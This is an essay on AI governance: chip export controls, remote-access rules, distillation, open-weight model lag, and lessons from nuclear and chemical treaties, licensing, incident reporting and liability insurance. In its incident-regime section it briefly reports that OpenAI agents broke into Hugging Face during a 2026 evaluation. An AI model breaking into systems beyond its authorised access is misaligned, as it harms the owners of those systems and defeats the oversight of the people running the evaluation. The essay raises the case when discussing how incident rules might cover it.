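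Klyman and Piliero respond to AI's many uses by proposing to regulate behaviour instead of the technology. Their precedents include the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres by warships and requires advance notice of some of them. They suggest adapting the notice requirement to large training runs. They also favour the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. All of these are commitments between governments, so people who reject the nuclear analogy can evidently still propose agreements between states.

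### How well suppliers can withhold chips

Since October 2022, the US government has used the dominance of three companies to keep the best chips from China: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

The early controls had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes smuggling and two mistakes in the first rules. Officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. They also relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data, and manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, even though the controls were supposed to hold Chinese manufacturers at 14 to 16 nanometres, an older and less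 capable generation.

Huawei's chip supports Horowitz and Kahn's prediction that the foreign lead in chipmaking is temporary. The drafting mistakes are weaker evidence, because officials can correct them. Washington allowed some of the chips that reached China to be sold there, so those sales don't show that it was unable to stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that the policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives the country high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

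Renting is a more serious problem because the customer never needs to possess a chip. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology describes remote access as the easiest way for organisations to avoid the controls. A chip register would not reveal these rentals, since every chip would be where its owner said it was.

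In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close what Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls the perceived "cloud loophole". In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its own rule without waiting for the Senate. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

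"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip like the H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

If those 750 chips averaged 40% of full speed for 90 days, they would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is over twice the limit in the draft treaty but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule therefore allows small training runs and would catch large ones, provided that each large run takes place in one data centre or in several linked ones. A Chinese company might still rent just under the rule's limit from each of several unconnected providers. It could run finished models that way, but training one large model would be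 much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule is a good example of controlling compute without a treaty. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. It works through American law and does not need Beijing's consent, but it depends on data-centre operators and chip suppliers knowing who their customers really are.

Chips are clearly harder to keep from others than Horowitz and Kahn's nuclear examples. The difference is one of degree, since Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite export controls. Chip controls have made computing power more expensive and less convenient for Chinese developers but have not shut them out.

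### Getting the abilities without the chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and Chinese companies have had a strong reason to look for them. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. The analysts thought Chinese companies were developing models more efficiently, while American companies used plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible.

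How long a limit on chips lasts depends on how fast this happens. Suppose a model takes *T* operations to train today, a developer without access to controlled chips can manage *H*, and the number of operations needed for the same ability halves every *m* months. The developer can match the model after:

*t* = *m* × log₂(*T*/*H*)

The owner who hid 1,000 chips for 90 days in the earlier example could perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations requires about 32 times as many, so the requirement would have to halve five times before the owner could meet it. That would take 40 months if the requirement halves every eight months, and 20 months if it halves every four. These rates are only illustrations. More hidden chips, or faster ones, would shorten both periods.

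Open-weight models shorten them much more, because their users skip the training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

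The delay was not much longer when the controls were newer. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025. American chip controls were in force throughout, yet the best open-weight models have stayed less than a year behind. Nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls. The true gap is probably wider than Raschka's figures, since AI companies may reach a score privately before they release the model.

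Benchmarks can overstate how useful a model is in practice, but this seems to have become less of a problem. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer models such as Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance.

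Distillation is another way around the chip controls. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves some of the research and computation that went into the stronger one. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to the chips that trained it. Distillation is not suspect in itself, since companies often distil their own models.

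In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

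Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations.

Some details of the advisory need caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. Other evidence supports the general claim. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the chip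 controls. This is evidence that distillation matters, but not that it is the main reason for Chinese progress.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of chip controls can reply that the controls only ever had to slow the spread of AI or cover the most capable models. Horowitz and Kahn partly agree. They write that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the policy question is then how to use that time.

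Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's strategic value is continuous helps the defenders of chip controls. A nonproliferation regime fails badly if one country gets one bomb. But if AI's value rises by degrees, controls that leave a rival with a somewhat weaker model can be partly successful. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. AI would then have something like a nuclear threshold, and a lead of a few months might matter enormously.

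But they also say that slightly older open models may be good enough for most business uses, for crime and for core military jobs such as intelligence and logistics. If so, a delay at the frontier would do little to limit those uses. The usefulness of a delay depends on which of three goals a government has.

Control of chips is most useful for limiting the largest training runs. A developer cannot download a model more capable than any that exists, and probably cannot build one by copying weaker models. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent drew the same conclusion about China, saying that a country that distils American models "can never get ahead of us". If he and the security agencies are right, limiting the leading developers would also slow the companies that copy them, because they would have fewer new abilities to copy. If Mao is right about self-reliance, Chinese companies could keep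 going while American ones paused, so a limit would have to bind both countries. Either way, better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computation.

Chip controls do little to stop existing AI abilities from spreading. Nobody can recall a published model, and running one takes far less computing power than training it. Control therefore has to come before release, when a national government can regulate the developer's decision to publish. Only a few companies can currently publish a model close to the frontier, and the leading ones are Chinese and American. Stopping them from releasing a particularly dangerous ability would take rules in both countries, and neither government has much reason to restrain its own companies alone. The spread of AI is therefore a good argument against relying on chip counts, but not against agreements between governments.

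American policy has been moving away from controls on models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, but not open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee now wants the United States to build its own open-weight alternative to the Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open competitor. Both concerns push Washington toward more open models, which is the opposite of nonproliferation.

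A government can also use the delay to prepare for abilities that will spread anyway. On Raschka's figures, after the public release of a model that finds software flaws, defenders might have two to six months before an open model matches it, and longer if the developer warned them before the release. That is enough time to patch many important programs, though not old equipment that nobody maintains. It is too little for slower work, such as improving defences against engineered diseases. Chip controls can lengthen the delay somewhat, but this helps only if people use the time to prepare.

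### Who gets left out

Controlling inputs also divides countries into those allowed to have the technology and those that are not. According to Hatz, even the researchers who proposed an adapted Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI acknowledge that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality.

The 2025 framework would have created such a club. It set up a global licensing system with tiers, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, counted 18 allies and partners that could receive advanced chips under a special exception. Partner countries and the industry protested. The framework is gone, but BIS's November rule contains a smaller version of the same inequality. Because of worries about smuggling, it added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. A Brazilian company may therefore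 need a licence for chips that an American company can install in Brazil without one.

Controls that look unfair can speed up the spread of AI they are meant to slow. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University held a workshop on the growing demand for "AI sovereignty", by which governments mostly mean freedom to make their own choices about AI. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, other countries reacted to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model that month mainly by worrying that Washington had a "kill switch". Fear of being cut off gives them a reason to build their own systems or adapt foreign open-weight ones.

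The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar resentment by promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. For AI, the workshop memo considers offering countries assured access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. Even countries that can do most things with "good enough" models may want the best ones for a few purposes. But many governments do not see the United States as a reliable partner. The exchange looks most feasible for countries with something to offer, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what poorer countries could offer. Many also care more about jobs and development than about catastrophic risks. The promise of access in Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 plan, "Chips for Peace", would face the same difficulties.

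### Whether compute governance overlooked diffusion

Horowitz and Kahn criticise supporters of compute governance who think the supply chain is concentrated enough for an IAEA-style regime. But Sastry and colleagues, in the best-known paper in that field, had already conceded much of this criticism in 2024, including the effect of better algorithms. According to Hatz, they also recognised that releasing a trained model creates a danger that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Their advice to use the time gained to build defences is close to Horowitz and Kahn's own question about what to do with that time.

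Other authors accounted for the spread of AI in their proposals, though one can dispute their choices. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to control chips and developers to secure their models' weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban some kinds of research, presumably because limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. OpenAI's leaders deliberately left models below their proposed threshold outside the new agency's control.

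The complaint applies more strongly to the technical schemes. Shavit's system for monitoring chips is designed to detect large training runs, but it does nothing about a model that someone has already published. Even if inspectors correctly verified that nobody had broken the limit, millions of people could be using a dangerous model trained before the limit took effect.

Nuclear specialists also recognized this problem. In 2023, two years before Horowitz and Kahn's commentary, Ian Stewart and Patricia Lewis both gave AI's intangibility as a reason not to copy the IAEA.

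## Were private developers and domestic law neglected?

Governments have had to regulate private industry to keep their promises under both the nuclear and the chemical weapons treaties. Critics who say that work on treaties drew attention away from rules for the companies that build AI assume that a treaty between governments leaves companies alone.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, so if the restricted activity takes place in private factories, each government has to pass its duties on to the owners through national law. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors and fuel plants, does much of this for nuclear safeguards. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. According to the NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S.–IAEA Safeguards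 Agreement*, it brought the protocol into force in 2009 to show that its commercial industry would carry the same burdens as industry in countries without nuclear weapons.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* and related rules turn those promises into duties for companies:

1. A company tells the NRC before it starts work that the safeguards agreement may cover.
2. It keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports its stocks and any changes to them.
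3. Companies that mine uranium, make certain equipment or do certain kinds of research also file declarations. Federal agencies compile these and submit them to Congress for review, and the government sends them to the IAEA.
4. If the IAEA chooses a site, the company has to admit its inspectors once the NRC has confirmed their credentials. An NRC employee stays with them and helps the company protect sensitive information.

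The IAEA seldom inspects facilities in the United States. In December 2020, the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* listed close to 300 facilities eligible for inspection. The IAEA had selected about 20 of them since 1980 and was then inspecting only one, a government storage vault. Four commercial fuel and enrichment plants sent it accounting data but were not regularly inspected. There is a legal way for international inspectors to enter American companies' facilities, but an AI agreement with China would have to use it far more often.

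The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because its rules are the same for every member and many of the sites it covers are ordinary businesses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) says national law is especially important for this reason. Article VII, as quoted by the OPCW, requires each government to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids governments to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW had completed 3,000 inspections of the chemical industry by August 2015.

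Britain publishes an unusually detailed account of how this works. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use the most tightly controlled chemicals, such as nerve agents, generally needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025 for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. Companies that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals must file declarations too.

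The OPCW made five inspections in Britain that year, three of them at sites making ordinary organic chemicals. In 2025, 66 organisations declared such production. At three visits a year, each could expect an OPCW inspection about once every 22 years. National officials therefore do most of the oversight, and the international visits give them and the companies a reason to keep accurate records.

An AI treaty could work much the same way, and Mark Daley's proposed agreement also relies on national record-keeping laws. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to stop AI developers from endangering humanity, so companies are its main target. They expect governments to settle many of the details separately, just as countries negotiated safeguards with the IAEA instead of writing them into the NPT.

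This arrangement depends on national enforcement. Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to let Chinese companies ignore limits that American courts would uphold. Exemptions also weaken it. American safeguards rules exempt facilities that the government associates with activities of direct national security significance. AI companies sell similar models to armed forces and to the public, so the same exemption could cover much of the industry.

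### What such a treaty leaves out

A company can obey an arms control treaty and still do a great deal of harm. A chemical plant that satisfies the OPCW might pollute a river or fix prices with its competitors, and other laws deal with that. Similarly, an AI developer could stay below a treaty's limit on training runs while selling a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, and the treaty would not compensate the people affected.

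Training caps, licences and inspections might also strengthen the largest companies. A cap would make it harder for newcomers to overtake the leaders, and licences and inspections would cost small firms more relative to their income.

Governments can write treaties about compensation. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, members make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident and require it to hold insurance or other financial cover. The best-known AI treaty proposals concentrate on preventing catastrophe and cover compensation, competition and ordinary product safety much less, so the critics have a point on those subjects.

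### Making developers prove that AI is safe

AI researchers have also borrowed from reactor safety, which is a different profession from arms control. Under "affirmative safety", a developer must show that its activities keep risk below a set level before it may go ahead. *Taking control* (2023) proposed this for training runs above a certain amount of computing power.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulation of AI developers might work. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The paper's sample figures are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These categories include some harms that arms control treaties leave out. The developer would present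 evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

The precedent is the NRC's aim that a reactor should have core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The United States has about 94 power reactors, so if each just met this aim, the country could expect one such accident roughly every 106 years. The NRC treats its overall safety goals as policy aims rather than as a simple test for granting a licence.

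*Taking control* misreads another of these goals as a 0.1% limit on the chance that a reactor increases cancer risks for its neighbours. Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 0.1% is a share of certain other risks that Americans face. A reactor specialist would probably have caught the mistake.

The sample figures for AI also need a unit of time or a number of models. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model, and companies released 50 models a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be:

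1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

That may be more than the public would accept, even though every model had passed.

Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have nothing comparable. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends the same standard but accepts that a watertight case may be impossible before a very advanced model has been trained. A regulator who applied the standard strictly might therefore have to stop frontier development altogether, which some supporters of the standard would welcome.

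### Licences and incident reports

The NRC requires nuclear companies to get permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes similar checks for AI. A regulator would examine a project before training, to prevent the model from being stolen or used irresponsibly, and again before deployment, deciding each time whether the developer could continue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares the NRC with the American regulators of aircraft and medicines, and argues that a licensing system for AI would be constitutional.

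Nuclear licensing has an advantage over the drug-style regulation that Afina and Lewis proposed. A reactor operator needs permission to run its plant even with no product to sell, so an AI regulator with similar powers could examine a model that a company uses only for its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of such internal use, notes that even the builder of a test reactor must first file a safety analysis and a security plan with the NRC. The study still describes the rules on toxins, new chemicals and pesticides as a better model, because an accident at a test reactor usually affects a smaller area than a chemical leak.

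Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) point out in *When code isn't law* that any such agency would face a difficulty with AI, because inspectors can compare a reactor with its design, but an AI system's behaviour emerges from training in ways that nobody specified. They still want a central authority that can issue licences, demand disclosures and intervene quickly, along with research into provably safe AI systems.

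A strong federal agency could also weaken state law. Under American nuclear law, only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of power plants, while states can decide whether a plant makes economic sense. According to *Federalism, the Atomic Energy Act, and Artificial Intelligence*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson have considered what the Atomic Energy Act might mean for state AI policy. If Congress copied the Act's division of powers, California and New York would have little say over catastrophic risks from AI.

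Regulators of nuclear power and aviation also learn from accidents and near misses. Ortega (2025) adapts their rules to AI in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer might argue, for example, that the model cannot help a person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws.

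An incident would be any event that weakened such a claim, even if nobody was hurt. If an amateur used the model to break into a test server, for example, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

This definition would cover many near misses, but a company whose safety case claimed very little would have little to report, so the agency would need the power to reject vague safety cases. Ortega also limits the scheme to publicly released systems, though he says the safety case could cover internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so a rule about public releases might not have covered them.

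### Nuclear liability law as a model

American utilities largely refused to enter the nuclear power business without affordable insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who would pay for an accident, made insurance compulsory and promised government help with losses above the insured amount. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Under his plan:

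- Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It would be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not its suppliers or customers.
- It would have a cap, set well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, to keep insurance affordable. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.
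- Every frontier developer would have to buy insurance.

He wants insurance as well as liability because a developer can't pay for damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, but would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer's expected cost is only $50 million, so it has too little reason to invest in safety. An insurer covering the full amount would have to charge at least $200 million a year to break even, and could charge less for a safer system. The richest developers can pay far more now than in 2024, which weakens the argument for insuring them but not smaller companies.

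Trout also expects the companies that most underestimate the danger to be among the most successful, because they will hold back least. Their insurance premiums would reflect the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own. Insurers might then act partly as regulators. The insurance pool that covers American reactors inspects plants and recommends improvements. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings the utility had ignored.

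The insurance record is less reassuring about very large disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers seem to successfully price the nuclear risk they bear, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover developers should have for incidents of different severity. Trout himself wants governments to handle uninsurable risks.

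These proposals came mostly from AI researchers and lawyers who had studied nuclear power. Trout was an independent researcher supported by an AI safety organisation, and Ortega worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but it rejects a comparison with the nuclear arms race.

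Supporters of such rules do not have to believe that AI could soon cause extinction. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) says the risk that today's language models will imminently lead to artificial general intelligence is hypothetical and unproven.

### The rules adopted by December 2026

Legislators have borrowed little directly from reactor regulation. The main laws require developers to assess risks, disclose how they manage them, and report incidents, but none sets a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. The table covers these laws and the main international instruments.

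| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Checks and penalties | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure models and report serious incidents | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Product-safety law |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Companies' voluntary safety policies |
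| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million for a first violation | California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315, effective January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors and state enforcement | Earlier state laws, with independent auditing |
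| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Governments that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of members; no inspectors | Human-rights treaties |
| G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct, 2023 | Developers that choose to follow it | Manage risks and share information | Voluntary | OECD principles on AI |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Publish safety frameworks | Voluntary | Companies' safety policies |
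| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The two governments | Hold talks and give warnings | None | Confidence-building measures |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before OpenAI called for something like an IAEA. According to Hatz, the act's approach to risk comes from product-safety law. The original proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models later. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) notes that France, Germany and Italy feared that regulating such models would stifle innovation. The EU reached a political agreement in December 2023, the year the IAEA proposal attracted the most attention.

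California's law followed a failed attempt at stronger regulation. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on large models without considering how people used them.

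Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who headed the Carnegie Endowment and had earlier co-directed Stanford's CISAC. Both institutions have long worked on nuclear policy, but Cuéllar's career was in law. The group recommended more transparency, independent assessment and incident reporting, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53.

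The duty to publish a safety framework also has an international origin. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and California required the largest developers to do so the following year. New York's legislators passed a stricter bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after they agreed to bring it closer to California's law. By November 2026, New York had opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

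The incident reports in these laws resemble nuclear practice, but aviation and cybersecurity regulators use them too, so the resemblance does not show where legislators got the idea. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, came from an organisation devoted to human rights. The treaty largely exempts national security and lets governments decide much of how its principles apply to private companies. A large developer therefore has more specific duties under California law than under the treaty.

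### Whether treaty work displaced domestic law

These histories contain little evidence that treaty work delayed domestic law. European legislators started work on the AI Act before the debate over an IAEA for AI and finished during it. In California, opponents of SB 1047 asked for federal rules instead of state ones, and Governor Newsom objected to the bill's design. Joe Biden's reporting rule for the largest training runs ended when Donald Trump replaced him. Company lobbying and party politics explain these setbacks better than a lack of attention to domestic law.

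Several people also worked on both subjects. Akash Wasil wrote about an "IAEA for AI" the same year he and his colleagues published *Affirmative safety*. *Taking control* demanded proof of safety and also proposed a global cap on training compute and a multinational AI consortium. Cullen O'Keefe made domestic regulation part of his international plan, and the Center for AI Safety supported a state bill before its founder wrote about deterrence.

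These people might have achieved more at home if they had ignored treaties, but they might also have been unable to argue that other countries could adopt similar rules, which legislators find persuasive. A firmer answer would require records of how researchers, funders and officials divided their time, which nobody appears to have compiled.

Everyday harms were more plausibly neglected than private developers or domestic law. Researchers who proposed treaties, safety cases or catastrophe insurance usually worried about the same extreme events. They gave less attention to competition, working conditions and faulty products, although *Affirmative safety* included discrimination and concentrated power. They might have kept the same priorities if they had worked on domestic law instead of treaties. The EU AI Act covers discrimination in hiring largely because other people, who worked on product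 safety and fundamental rights, wrote rules about it.

The critics' alternatives also involve agreements between governments. Horowitz and Kahn recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union and the Law of the Sea convention. Only the first is purely domestic. They object to the nuclear model but accept international rules in principle.

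### Many institutions instead of one

In March 2024, less than a year after OpenAI's post, Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single global institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over all the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, development funds, networks of cities and groups of private companies.

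They give this system four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. Each job could have different members. Almost every country might help assess the evidence, while a few with advanced AI negotiated about security. Companies could have formal seats in some bodies, much as employers and workers sit beside governments in the International Labour Organization. This would give private developers a direct role in international governance, though they might use it to weaken the rules.

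Civil aviation offers a model for enforcing standards. ICAO audits governments, not airlines, but its members are expected to bar airlines that break the rules from their airspace. Countries could similarly deny a non-compliant AI developer access to their markets. The threat would matter to a company that wanted foreign customers, but it would have less effect on a secret government project or an open-weight model that anyone could download.

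Klein and Patrick acknowledge that overlapping institutions can duplicate each other's work and leave gaps. Governments that dislike one body can turn to another or set up a rival. The state laws are already slightly inconsistent, since a developer may have 15 days to report an incident in California but only 72 hours in New York. A more serious gap is that no institution can order both American and Chinese developers to stop a dangerous project.

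How much that gap matters depends on the danger. National regulators can deal with discriminatory software or a badly tested product without an agreement between China and the United States, but they cannot settle a race between the two countries, which is why some people still want a treaty. A regime complex can include a treaty alongside domestic law and voluntary standards. According to Röhrlich, nuclear governance also began with national, regional and international bodies competing to write the rules, partly to claim leadership in the field.
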